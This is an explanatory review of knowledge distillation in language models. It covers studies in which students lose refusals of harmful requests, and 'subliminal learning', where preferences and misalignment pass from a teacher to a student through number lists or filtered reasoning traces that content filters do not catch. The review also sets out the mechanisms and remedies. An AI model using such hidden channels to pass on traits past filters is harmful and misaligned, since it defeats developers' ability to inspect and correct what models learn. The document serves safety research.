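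### Agreement with the teacher

The oldest evidence concerns fidelity, meaning how closely a student matches its teacher's outputs. Stanton and colleagues showed in 2021 that a student image classifier could be more accurate than its teacher while often disagreeing with it. Ramesh and colleagues later found a similar gap between accuracy and agreement with the teacher in language models.

A fidelity score also depends partly on chance. Cui and Pei added random noise to the outputs of a model that predicts house prices, and distilled 1,000 students at each noise level. With linear regression, the variance between students grew in proportion to the variance of the noise, and with neural networks it grew faster. Sampling a language model's answers introduces similar noise, so one student's agreement with its teacher is weak evidence of how faithful another student will be.

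### Confidence

A model's stated confidence is useful if it matches how often the model is right. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested for this match in self-distillation, where a student may copy the certainty of a teacher that has more information.

Researchers asked two models to end each answer with a confidence score, then trained them with a teacher that was given either an expert's answer or feedback on the student's own attempt. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B in percent. "Ranking" is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, with ties counted as failures.

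| Training | Science: accuracy | Science: confidence | Tool use: accuracy | Tool use: confidence | Tool use: ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 89.7 | 64.7 | 97.1 | 39.6 |
| Teacher sees expert's answer | 49.1 | 97.2 | 67.6 | 99.6 | 8.5 |
| Teacher sees feedback | 80.6 | 93.5 | 66.2 | 97.3 | 50.4 |
| Teacher sees expert's answer, confidence corrected | 50.0 | 38.2 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 55.5 |

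In experiments by Zhang, Peng and colleagues, distillation raised stated confidence for both models, on both tasks and with both kinds of teacher. Accuracy rose more in every case, so the gap between the two narrowed. These figures support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that distillation makes overconfidence worse. The clearest loss was in one model's ranking, which fell from 39.6% to 8.5%. When nearly every answer comes with a confidence close to 100%, users can't use the scores to spot the wrong ones. But the same training raised the other model's ranking in tool use from 35.1% to 50.3%.

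Overconfidence also occurs without distillation. Qwen3-8B trained with reinforcement learning alone was slightly worse calibrated than the version distilled from a teacher that was given feedback. Its average calibration error was 0.169 compared with 0.157 in science, and 0.304 compared with 0.298 in tool use.

In the correction in the last row, the student attempts each training question several times, and its success rate replaces the confidence score in the training text. Eight attempts per question were enough. The correction did not reduce accuracy. In tool use it brought confidence to within a point of accuracy, but in science it left the student underconfident.

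These experiments do not cover students that learn from a separate, larger teacher. Wang cites earlier studies showing that well-calibrated confidence does not automatically pass from teacher to student.

### Invented facts and needless rechecking

The most detailed evidence on invented facts comes from teachers that researchers deliberately made hard to copy. In *Distillation Traps and Guards*, Zhan, Jing and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to keep a teacher accurate while moving its outputs away from those of a small model. One such teacher, based on Qwen3-8B, solved 65.1% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 62.5% for the original. But distilling it into a 1.7-billion-parameter student cut the student's accuracy from 52.6% to 21.5%.

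Zhan and colleagues then looked at questions that students had usually answered correctly before distillation but got wrong afterward. Some of the new answers were fluent but false. In other cases, the student reached the right answer, checked it, and changed it to a wrong one. When the teacher continued from the same point, it kept the right answer 89% to 95% of the time. The researchers found the first cases by hand and used a language model to find similar ones, so the cases don't measure how often students fail in these ways.

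They also suggest that guessing shows up as a wide gap between how often at least one of 16 answers is right and how often the most common answer is right. But by this measure, distillation did not increase guessing. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, the gap was 41.5 points for the original Qwen student and 29.9 for the one that collapsed.

Students of ordinary teachers did not collapse, but they scored lower on some open-ended requests even as their benchmark accuracy rose. Distillation raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 29.7% to about 45%. On one set of open-ended requests, its average score from a grading model fell from 0.62 to between 0.48 and 0.56, depending on the method.

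Ordinary reasoning students also tend to be wrong more often when they write longer answers. *OpenThoughts* (2025), which describes a collection of reasoning traces and the OpenThinker models trained on them, compares several answers to the same problem. DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter Qwen student averaged 55.0% on AIME 2024, but scored 66.7% when only its shortest answer to each problem was counted and 36.7% when only its longest was. Because the comparison is within each problem, the gap is not just a result of harder problems getting longer answers. But the comparison does not show that rechecking caused the errors, since a student may write more because it has already made a mistake. It also does not show that the teacher's long answers were any more reliable.

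### Altered inputs

A student can match its teacher's score on a test but make more errors when the questions change slightly. Wang cites MetaCompress, a method for testing distilled code models. It changes a program in ways that should not affect the result, such as renaming a variable, and checks whether the student still behaves like its teacher. Under adversarial attacks, which are changes meant to cause errors, students' performance fell by up to 285% more than their teachers' did. With a gap that large, a student would lose 38.5 points if its teacher lost 10. MetaCompress also found differences in behaviour of up to 62% that accuracy tests had not detected. Both figures are maximums, so typical figures may be much smaller.

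Reasoning students can be fragile in the same way. *OpenThoughts* tests models on simple puzzles, collecting 100 answers to each of several versions that need the same reasoning. OpenThinker-32B was right almost every time on two versions and almost never on a third. The accuracy of OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less.

Distillation may not have caused this. QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model trained partly with reinforcement learning, varied about as much as the distilled models did. It was the teacher for OpenThinker3-7B, which may have inherited its fragility instead of losing a strength the teacher had. On average, the larger distilled models also did far better on these puzzles than much larger conventional models, which scored below 20%.

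### Rare knowledge

Wang lists rare knowledge as a possible loss, but the supporting studies mostly examine how varied generated text is and what happens when models train on it repeatedly. They do not measure which facts a student loses in a single distillation.

There is still reason to expect some loss. A fact that is relevant to one prompt in a million has a 45% chance of never coming up in a set of 800,000 samples, the size DeepSeek used for its R1 students. The student could then reproduce that fact only if it had learned it in its own pretraining, and a smaller model usually retains fewer such facts. The loss would barely change the score on an ordinary knowledge test. To measure it, researchers would have to sort facts by how common they are, then test the teacher, the student and the student's starting model on each group.

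### Range of solutions

A model that tries different approaches to a problem is more likely to find one that works. Researchers measure this with pass@K, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $K$ attempts. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the model solves it at least once with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, as in rejection sampling.

*Towards Understanding On-Policy Distillation through the Lens of Test-Time Scaling* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured pass@K before and after on-policy distillation for eight student–teacher pairs. Accuracy on a single attempt rose for all eight. The table gives pass@K in percent at the largest number of attempts tested, which was 1,024 for mathematics and facts and at most 512 for code.

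| Subject | Student | Teacher | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Qwen3-4B-Base after reinforcement learning | 73.3 | 65.4 |
| Mathematics | R1-Distill-1.5B | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B | 87.5 | 83.5 |
| Mathematics | R1-Distill-1.5B | JustRL-1.5B | 87.5 | 85.0 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 79.2 | 83.5 |
| Code | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B | 52.3 | 59.5 |
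| Code | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 52.3 | 70.1 |
| Facts | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning | 29.1 | 38.0 |
| Facts | Qwen3-1.7B | SESA-8B-search | 29.1 | 37.6 |

Three of the four mathematics students did better when given one attempt per problem but worse when given many. A made-up example with two problems shows how this can happen. Before training, the student solves the first problem in 50% of attempts and the second in 0.5%. After training, it solves the first in 80% and the second in 0.1%. Its average accuracy on one attempt rises from 25% to 40%. With 1,024 attempts, the student almost always solves the first problem at least once, both before and after training, but its chance of solving the second at least once falls from 99% to 64%. Ge and colleagues prove that on-policy distillation can have this effect even when the teacher is better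 than the student on every problem.

They found such reversals in 10 of 16 mathematics comparisons, and in 12 of 16 with a different training set. Neither training set produced any in code or facts. They also tried five versions of on-policy distillation on the first pair in the table, including one that used forward KL, and several caused reversals.

The mathematics tests are small. On AIME 2024, the first student gained 7.8 points on a single attempt but lost 16.7 points at 1,024 attempts. The contest has only 30 problems, so that loss amounts to five problems. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Some of the apparent loss may therefore reflect fewer lucky guesses rather than fewer ways of solving problems. With only 16 attempts, Zhan and colleagues' ordinary students solved more mathematics problems after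 distillation than before.

A user who asks each question once is better off with the distilled student. The loss matters to someone who samples hundreds of answers and checks them all, and to a developer who plans to train the student further with reinforcement learning, because the model learns nothing from a problem it never solves.

The choice of teacher affects how much the student loses, and Ge and colleagues found a way to compare two teachers before training. They check which teacher more strongly favours the student's correct answers over its wrong ones, giving more weight to hard problems when $K$ is large. This method picked the teacher that led to the higher pass@K in 148 of 177 comparisons.

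### Refusals and harmful answers

Mathematics and coding benchmarks do not test whether a model refuses harmful requests, so a student can lose this behaviour without its scores changing. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 32-billion-parameter models 1,000 harmful questions from the BeaverTails collection. *OpenThoughts* reports results for 7-billion-parameter models on 400 prompts from HarmBench, another safety test. The table shows how often each model gave a harmful answer. The Instruct models are Alibaba's own chat versions of Qwen.

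| Model | Starting point | Test | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | – | BeaverTails | 16.7% |
| s1.1-32B | Instruct model | BeaverTails | 60.4% |
| LIMO-32B | Instruct model | BeaverTails | 29.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Base model | BeaverTails | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | HarmBench | 14.5% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Instruct model | HarmBench | 55.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Mathematics base model | HarmBench | 30.5% |

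The models that started from an Instruct model clearly refused fewer harmful requests after training on reasoning examples. The size of the drop depended on the data, since s1.1 became far more harmful than LIMO. OpenThinker3 did not become more willing to answer harmless questions, as it wrongly refused 5.6% of them, compared with 4.4% for the Instruct model.

The BeaverTails figures probably overstate the danger, because the test covers offensive language as well as serious harm. One question Huang, Hu and colleagues use to illustrate the problem asks for a Spanish swear word.

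*The Hidden Risks of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) also reports that a distilled R1 model did worse than the original in every safety test. A Chinese test gave more mixed results. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek's six R1 students with Instruct models of the same sizes. Four of the six students were worse at recognising risky content, but four of the six gave fewer harmful answers. Only the 70-billion-parameter student allows a clean before-and-after comparison, because DeepSeek trained it from an Instruct model. Its accuracy at recognising risks fell from 87.4% to 82.6%, but it also gave fewer harmful answers, with the rate falling from 6.9% to 3.5%.

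### Removed or never taught

Most of DeepSeek's students started from base models, so they didn't have a chat model's refusals to lose. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) traces the history of two of them, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student and the 8-billion-parameter Llama student. R1 went through a stage of reinforcement learning in which some rewards came from a safety model trained on 106,000 prompts labelled safe or unsafe. There is no record of similar safety training for the students. Comparing them with Instruct models therefore shows the effect of training the students never had. The table doesn't compare the students with their base models, so DeepSeek's training may even have made them safer than the models they started from.

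The students seem to have picked up some refusals from R1's traces. Yamaguchi and colleagues gave the Llama student a request about identity theft and wrote the first sentence of its reasoning. The student refused all 15 times when that sentence described someone asking how to commit the crime, but almost always complied when it presented the question as something the student was trying to work out. The same sentences had broadly similar effects on the Qwen student. Both students learned from R1, so they may have picked up the same links between an opening sentence and a refusal.

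Many reasoning datasets contain no examples of refusals for a student to learn from. The dataset in *Imprinting* (2026), for example, consists of answers to science and mathematics questions and includes no harmful requests. Training on harmless data can also weaken a student's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests.

Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, show this with three small chat models. They trained these students by logit transfer from larger chat models in the same families, using about 15,000 ordinary instructions. They also varied whether each model saw the text with its usual chat markers, which separate the user's words from the model's. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded for two of the students.

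| Chat markers in training | Llama student, HarmBench | Gemma student, SORRY-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 12.2 | 16.0 |
| Neither model | 29.8 | 19.2 |
| Teacher only | 11.4 | 16.9 |
| Student only | 13.4 | 18.3 |
| Both models | 39.8 | 51.4 |

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's format is the main cause of the losses. But in their figures, all the large losses occurred when both models used markers or neither did, which suggests that the losses depend on whether the two formats match. A mismatch may simply have made the student learn less of everything.

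The teacher does not always cause the damage. When the researchers fine-tuned the Gemma student on the same instructions without a teacher, 53.2% of harmful requests succeeded, slightly more than with one. The teacher did make the Llama student less safe, as 39.8% of harmful requests succeeded with a teacher, compared with 22.5% after fine-tuning alone.

Putting refusals in the training data does not guarantee a safe student either. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes an effort to teach student models to refuse as OpenAI's o1-mini does. Attempts to bypass the teacher's safeguards succeeded only 3.1% of the time, yet its students became less safe than they were before distillation. One proposed explanation is that distillation magnifies small flaws in the teacher, but the study does not establish this.

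*How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) suggests another reason. In some safety traces, the teacher hesitates over whether to help with a harmful request. Safety filters tend to miss mild hesitation because it is not harmful in itself, but a student that learns to hesitate may sometimes end up helping with such requests.

### Harmless losses, repairs and better students

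Some losses are welcome. In *SafeSteer* (2026), the teacher had been pushed so far towards refusing that it turned down nearly all of 805 harmless requests. On-policy distillation passed the teacher's safety on to the student, but not its excessive refusals.

Further training can also restore refusals, but it sometimes makes the student much worse at reasoning. Huang, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned s1.1 on 1,000 short refusals, and its rate of harmful answers fell from 60.4% to 0.8%. But its average score on three reasoning tests fell from 63.4% to 32.5%, below the Instruct model's 40.8%. Fine-tuning on safety examples with longer reasoning left the average at 56.3%, but the student still gave harmful answers to 30.8% of questions.

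This loss may come from training on safety data alone. Zhang, Lei and colleagues trained R1 and its six students on a mix of about 50,000 safety examples and reasoning traces. The models' refusal rate on risky questions rose by 18.4 points, with no significant decline in mathematics, science or coding.

The source of the safety examples may also matter. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports that data from Qwen3-8B made an R1 student 25.3% safer but noticeably worse at reasoning. When a model learned from safe answers it had written itself, its reasoning stayed intact.

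Some students outperform their teachers. In *OpenThoughts*, models classified US Supreme Court opinions as conservative, liberal or neither. R1 was right 73.9% of the time, while its student, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 27.1% before training. The researchers had R1 answer 2,000 examples five times each and kept only the answers that agreed with the majority. Training on those answers raised the student's score to 81.9%. When the researchers used expert labels to select the answers instead, the student scored only slightly higher, at 82.8%. A student can therefore beat its teacher if developers filter out enough of the teacher's mistakes, and for this task they could do that without knowing the right answers.

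## Traits that pass through unrelated data

Developers often filter a teacher's answers before training a student on them, but filtering removes a trait only if it is visible in the text. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed that a student can also acquire a teacher's trait from data with no evident connection to it, such as lists of numbers. They called this effect subliminal learning.

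### Owls and numbers

In the main experiment, researchers used a system prompt to tell one of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models that it loved owls. This model, the teacher, then continued lists of numbers such as "285, 574, 384". The researchers threw out every answer that broke a strict number format and fine-tuned the original model on the rest, without the owl prompt. Then they asked this student questions such as what its favourite animal was.

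The results appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's accompanying press release, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students mentioned their teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time. A student whose teacher had no favourite mentioned that same animal or tree 12% of the time, so training on numbers does not by itself explain the change.

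Misalignment, here meaning a general tendency to give harmful answers, passed on in the same way. Even after Cloud and colleagues removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, the student of a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers. Liu, Dong and colleagues measured this in open models in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026). Training on a misaligned teacher's numbers raised Qwen2.5-7B's share of misaligned answers from zero to 29.5%. Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed, reaching 0.6%.

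Few developers train models on random numbers, so the results with ordinary data matter more. Cloud and colleagues found the same effect when the teacher wrote code, and when a misaligned teacher wrote reasoning traces for math problems. The misaligned teacher's student became misaligned even though the researchers kept only traces that were correct and looked harmless. Students of aligned teachers did not become misaligned.

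Hints that the filters missed probably don't explain the transfer. The researchers looked for hints by hand and with language models, and found none. Tests with different students gave better evidence. Training on numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher changed another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5, which should also have learned from any hint with an ordinary meaning. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because both came from the same checkpoint.

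### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved that some transfer is to be expected in a simple case. Suppose that teacher and student start with the same weights $\theta_0$, and a little training moves the teacher to

$$\theta_T = \theta_0 + \varepsilon\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the direction of the change and $\varepsilon$ is its small size. Now give both models any inputs at all. Let $J$ be the matrix of rates at which the outputs change with each weight. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by $\varepsilon J\Delta$. If the student takes one gradient step of size $\eta$ to reduce half the squared difference, its weights change by

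$$\delta = \eta\varepsilon\,J^{\top}J\Delta$$

The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is therefore

$$\delta\cdot\Delta = \eta\varepsilon\,\|J\Delta\|^2 \ge 0$$

The overlap cannot be negative, so to first order no choice of inputs can push the student away from the teacher. When the overlap is positive, a small enough step brings the student's weights closer to the teacher's, as *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) also derives. If the teacher's change was a gradient step that increased its preference for owls, the student's step increases the student's preference for owls too.

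Language models usually train on cross-entropy instead of squared error. This changes $J^{\top}J$ to $J^{\top}\Lambda J$, where $\Lambda$ is the covariance matrix of the softmax probabilities (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026, *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*). The overlap still cannot be negative.

A toy model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows why the shared start matters. Both weights begin at zero. The model's preference for owls is $a + b$, and its answer to a number prompt is $3a + b$. Training the teacher to prefer owls moves both weights to 0.1, which changes its answer to the number prompt from 0 to 0.4. A student that takes one step towards that answer, with $\eta = 0.1$, ends with $a = 0.12$ and $b = 0.04$. Its preference for owls rises to 0.16, although it trained only on the number prompt. If a student from another family computes the number answer in the same way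 but its preference for owls is $a - 4b$, the same step lowers that preference by 0.04.

### Where real training departs from it

The theorem covers one small training step, while real training takes hundreds or thousands. It also assumes that the student trains on the teacher's exact outputs, but a student trained on text gets only sampled tokens. Finally, it assumes that training has changed the teacher's weights. In the owl experiment, the teacher was the original model with a prompt, so its weights were the same as the student's starting weights.

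Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, studied subliminal learning over many training steps. They repeated an experiment by Cloud and colleagues with a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The network has ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned the digits using only the first ten. The student started from the same random weights as the teacher and learned to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise. It then recognised 55.3% of real digits on average, compared with about 10% for guessing. Unlike Hinton's student, which recognised threes after training only on other digits, this student had trained on no digit images.

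At each step, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's gradient with the one that would have improved its digit recognition. The two pointed in broadly the same direction at 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. When they removed this small shared part from each update, digit-recognition accuracy fell to 10.1%, so the weak alignment had evidently added up to a large effect. The student still matched the teacher's extra outputs as well as before.

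The size of the teacher's change also matters. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (Zhang and Chen, 2026), which tests ordinary networks as well as quantum ones, students improved as their teachers moved further from the shared initialization, then got worse beyond a certain distance.

Zhang and Chen also show that the effect the theorem guarantees can be close to zero. They trained a teacher to confuse trousers with sandals in pictures of clothes, then trained a student to match only the teacher's digit outputs on pictures of digits. Two convolutional networks, a standard design for images, passed on almost none of the confusion. A simpler network with a very narrow hidden layer passed on about 41% of it, and wider versions passed on less. If the outputs the student sees hardly depend on the weights behind a trait, $J\Delta$ is close to zero for that trait and little of it can pass to the student.

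### Must teacher and student share a base model?

The theorem leaves open whether traits can transfer between models with different starting points. According to the abstract of the *Nature* version, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, the effect occurs only when the base models are the same or "behaviourally matched".

Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) reported exceptions in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. They used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models available in versions that differ in their initial weights, their training text or the order of that text. Each teacher learned to prefer an animal and then wrote numbers. Thousands of students trained on those numbers under varied settings, while control students trained on numbers from the unmodified base model.

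The table shows the share of students that had a higher probability of naming the animal than every control. The last column gives the median gain among only those students, so it overstates the typical effect.

| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
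| Pythia, different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Pythia, both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| OLMo, same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, same initial weights, different text | 37% | 2.1 |
| OLMo, different initial weights, same text | 48% | 3.4 |
| OLMo, both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 |
| Between Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

In every row, far more students succeed than chance would produce, so transfer does not require a shared base model, though sharing one makes a great difference. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models tended to come after long training that had damaged the student's general language ability, and a developer would probably notice that damage.

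The effect between families is hard to see with larger models and a more ordinary amount of training. Liu and colleagues trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma students on numbers from each of the three. Students named owls 7% to 29% of the time when the owl-loving teacher was the same model, but at most 2.1% of the time when it came from another family, even though the researchers had picked the number lists expected to affect each student most. Misaligned answers stayed below 1% in every cross-family pair, compared with 45.2% when Qwen taught Qwen.

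Transfer between model families looks stronger when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. Tang and colleagues had students continue ordinary text and trained them on the next-token probabilities of a teacher with a preference for bears. The preference passed in 26 of 30 pairs of different models. This is easier to explain than the number experiments. Although the text never mentions bears, the teacher assigns a probability to "bear" at every position, and the student learns to match it. When training used only the teacher's ten most likely tokens, removing animal names from the loss greatly reduced transfer within one model and nearly eliminated it from a 160-million-parameter Pythia to a 410-million-parameter one.

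Teaching a trait and acquiring one seem to be separate abilities, so a model that fails a test of one may still be capable of the other. Tang and colleagues paired checkpoints from different stages of Pythia's pretraining as teachers and students. The checkpoint at 85,000 steps hardly responded to any teacher's numbers, but teachers made from it had a strong effect on later checkpoints.

The same-model case is relevant to many developers because it covers self-distillation and most merging of specialist models. Hidden traits pass most easily in these arrangements.

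### How robust the effect is

van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the animal experiment and confirmed the main result in Qwen2.5-7B. Gemma 3 4B showed a weaker effect, and Ministral 8B showed almost none. They also tried politicians, and in one case the effect was enormous. A Qwen student of a teacher that favoured Trump named him in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for the control.

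Qwen students whose teachers preferred elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the controls did. Across all the Qwen students whose teachers preferred an animal, only about half of the answers named a single animal as instructed, down from 99%, so the training had disrupted more than their preferences. Students also picked up preferences from chess moves, though more weakly than from numbers. Lists of one-digit numbers transmitted preferences more strongly than lists of three-digit numbers, although the researchers had expected the opposite because one-digit numbers leave less room for a signal.

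Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on how the student is trained. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computing resources by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition to them. A setting called rank determines the size of that addition. Most published experiments with open models use LoRA. Nief and colleagues found that transfer in Qwen was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights.

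The transfer also depended heavily on the system prompt. One Qwen student was trained on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, using Qwen's default system prompt, which begins "You are Qwen". It mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same prompt and in 12.9% without a system prompt. The original model's rate was 8.9%. Applying the LoRA weights only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect for the two animals shown, so the preference had become tied to a word that was always present in training.

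Calling the whole effect an artifact goes too far, because Tang and colleagues found transfer in a small Pythia model when they trained all its weights with the simplest form of gradient descent. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outsiders can't tell whether the original GPT-4.1 result relied on LoRA. The dependence on the prompt should still reassure some developers, since a preference that vanishes when the system prompt changes is less likely to matter in use. But testing a student under only one system prompt can miss a trait.

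### What carries the trait

Researchers have proposed several explanations, which answer somewhat different questions. One is that the signal lies mostly in divergence tokens, the positions where teachers with different traits would predict different next tokens. After "285, 574," for instance, an owl-loving teacher might be most likely to write 384 and a cat-loving one 391. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) summarises experiments by Schrodi and colleagues, who found that these positions are rare and that leaving them out of the student's loss removes most of the transfer.

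An earlier explanation for this transfer was that particular numbers are entangled with particular words. Raising a model's probability for "owl" also raises its probability for "087", and putting "087" in a prompt can make the model favour owls. Entanglement can't be the whole explanation, because Schrodi and colleagues still found transfer after removing the entangled numbers from the training data.

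In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) argue that the student mostly learns one direction at those positions. As a language model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to the activations to change the model's behaviour. Blank and colleagues calculated the average shift in the teacher's activations caused by the owl prompt, or by a prompt for another trait, and used it as a steering vector.

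They then tested it at both ends:

- When they removed this vector from the prompted teacher, its numbers no longer passed on the trait.
- When they added the vector to a teacher without the prompt, its numbers did pass on the trait.
- Training shifted the student's own activations in nearly the same direction as the teacher's.
- Undoing the student's shift removed more than half of the acquired behaviour.

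This account partly explains why the theorem's reasoning applies to a prompted teacher. A prompt changes no weights, but adding a vector to the activations has the same effect as changing some of them. The account also helps explain why some traits pass and others don't. Across 16 animals, students generally came to prefer the ones that the steering vector could make the original model prefer, with a rank correlation of about 0.75. For the four animals where steering had no effect, students acquired no preference either.

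It also explains why transfer fails between model families, since the same vector means different things in different models. Blank and colleagues found that a model's own vector usually made it better at predicting its own numbers, but an OLMo vector made OLMo worse at predicting Qwen's. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report a result that points the same way, in which adding random noise to the weights of both teacher and student increased transfer by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama. They take this as a sign that the signal depends on quirks of the weights unrelated to meaning.

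Tang and colleagues found that a trait passed on better when its vector steered well, but the link disappeared once they controlled for the strength of the teacher's preference. This weakens some of the evidence for steering vectors. Blank and colleagues concluded that transfer in language models needs an optimiser, such as Adam, that adjusts the step size for each weight. Tang and colleagues achieved transfer with plain gradient descent, which contradicts that conclusion, at least for small models.

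The simplest way a trait could pass through lists of numbers is by how often each number appears. To test this, Tang and colleagues counted the first numbers in 10,000 of the teacher's answers, then replaced every number in the unmodified model's answers with a random draw from those counts. The new lists matched the teacher's frequencies, but no number depended on the prompt or on the numbers before it. Training on these lists preserved 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia and 5% to 36% in OLMo. In earlier studies of GPT-4.1 nano, Qwen and Gemma, shuffling a teacher's numbers across all its answers removed most of the transfer. So frequencies account for much of the transfer in some models, while the order and context of the numbers matter more in others.

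These explanations are compatible, because a vector in the teacher's activations can change both how often the teacher writes 384 and when, and the student can recover a similar vector from either change. No single example needs to contain much evidence of the trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier that did barely better than chance at telling a panda-loving teacher's lists from ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues scored each example by how much more likely the biased prompt made it. These scores had correlations of only 0.05 to 0.27 with the effect of a single update, but 0.77 to 0.85 with the student's drift towards the trait after 200 steps.

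Weak signals also explain why these experiments usually need thousands of examples. Chen and colleagues gave a teacher a known steering vector and trained only a steering vector in the student. With the teacher's full next-token probabilities, the student recovered the teacher's vector almost exactly from a few hundred number lists. With sampled text, it fell well short even after tens of thousands. Both kinds of training initially push the student in almost the same direction, but that direction is distorted because some parts of the vector affect the task more than others. Further training corrects the distortion by magnifying the parts with weaker effects, which also magnifies the noise in sampled text. A developer who distils from full probabilities may therefore pass on a trait with far less data.

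### When the student writes the text

In on-policy distillation, the student trains on its own text rather than the teacher's. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, May 2026) showed that misalignment still passes from teacher to student.

Fine-tuning on narrow sets of harmful answers, such as bad medical advice, made the teachers misaligned. The students started from the same well-behaved model and trained on either harmless general prompts covering 29 subjects or mathematics problems. When the teacher wrote answers to the general prompts, another model filtered out any that looked misaligned. The table gives the percentage of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to medical and sports questions that were misaligned but coherent. The original model's rate was 6.7% and the teachers' average was 83.3%.

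| Training | General prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on the teacher's answers | 57.6 | 25.6 |
| On-policy distillation | 67.2 | 24.5 |
| Matching the teacher's full probabilities on its answers | 71.5 | 31.8 |

On-policy distillation passed on more misalignment than fine-tuning on the teacher's answers when the prompts were general, but not when they were mathematical. All three methods passed on much less with mathematics prompts, despite using more than six times as many. The general prompts asked for things such as advice and criticism, which are close to what the tests measured, so they are not unrelated data in the way that numbers are. Mathematics is therefore the stricter test of subliminal learning, and on-policy distillation still more than tripled the rate of misalignment there.

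Askin and colleagues tested whether the student became misaligned because the teacher had rewarded a few harmful answers that the student wrote. They filtered the student's answers before each update, which removed 15% to 20% of them, and the student became just as misaligned. The signal must therefore also be in the scores that the teacher gives to harmless text, where a content filter cannot detect it.

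They also separated the teacher's influence from that of the text by having one Qwen3-14B model score answers that another had written. The teacher mattered far more than the model that wrote the answers. With a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring, the student's misalignment rate was 52.8% after training on that teacher's own answers and 51.7% after training on answers from a model misaligned on summarising sports texts. When the sports model scored the medical model's answers instead, the rate was 12.8%.

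### Remedies and their costs

Several remedies work only against a trait that the developer already suspects. To find and mask divergence tokens, the developer has to know which traits to compare. Removing a steering vector and inoculation prompting also require knowing the trait. Inoculation prompting adds the prompt that produced the trait to the student's training examples, so that training puts less pressure on the student to learn the trait itself.

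Liu and colleagues' method also targets a known trait. They measure how far the student drifts towards the behaviour that the biased prompt would produce, and add a penalty whenever the drift leaves a narrow range. A general penalty on any departure from the original model can reduce misalignment as much, but in their Qwen test it lowered accuracy on the number task by about 12 points.

Liminal training can be used without knowing what the trait is. It adds a KL penalty that keeps the student close to the original model during the first pass through the data, then gradually fades to zero. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026) tested it on five models in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*. The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with each remedy. For liminal training, it gives the average rise, in percentage points, in the probability of naming the teacher's favourite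 animal.

| Remedy and setting | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the remedy | Cost in task accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift penalty, misaligned answers, Qwen | 29.5% | 6.4% | None measured |
| Drift penalty, owl preference, Qwen | 30.7% | 1.7% | 0.1 points |
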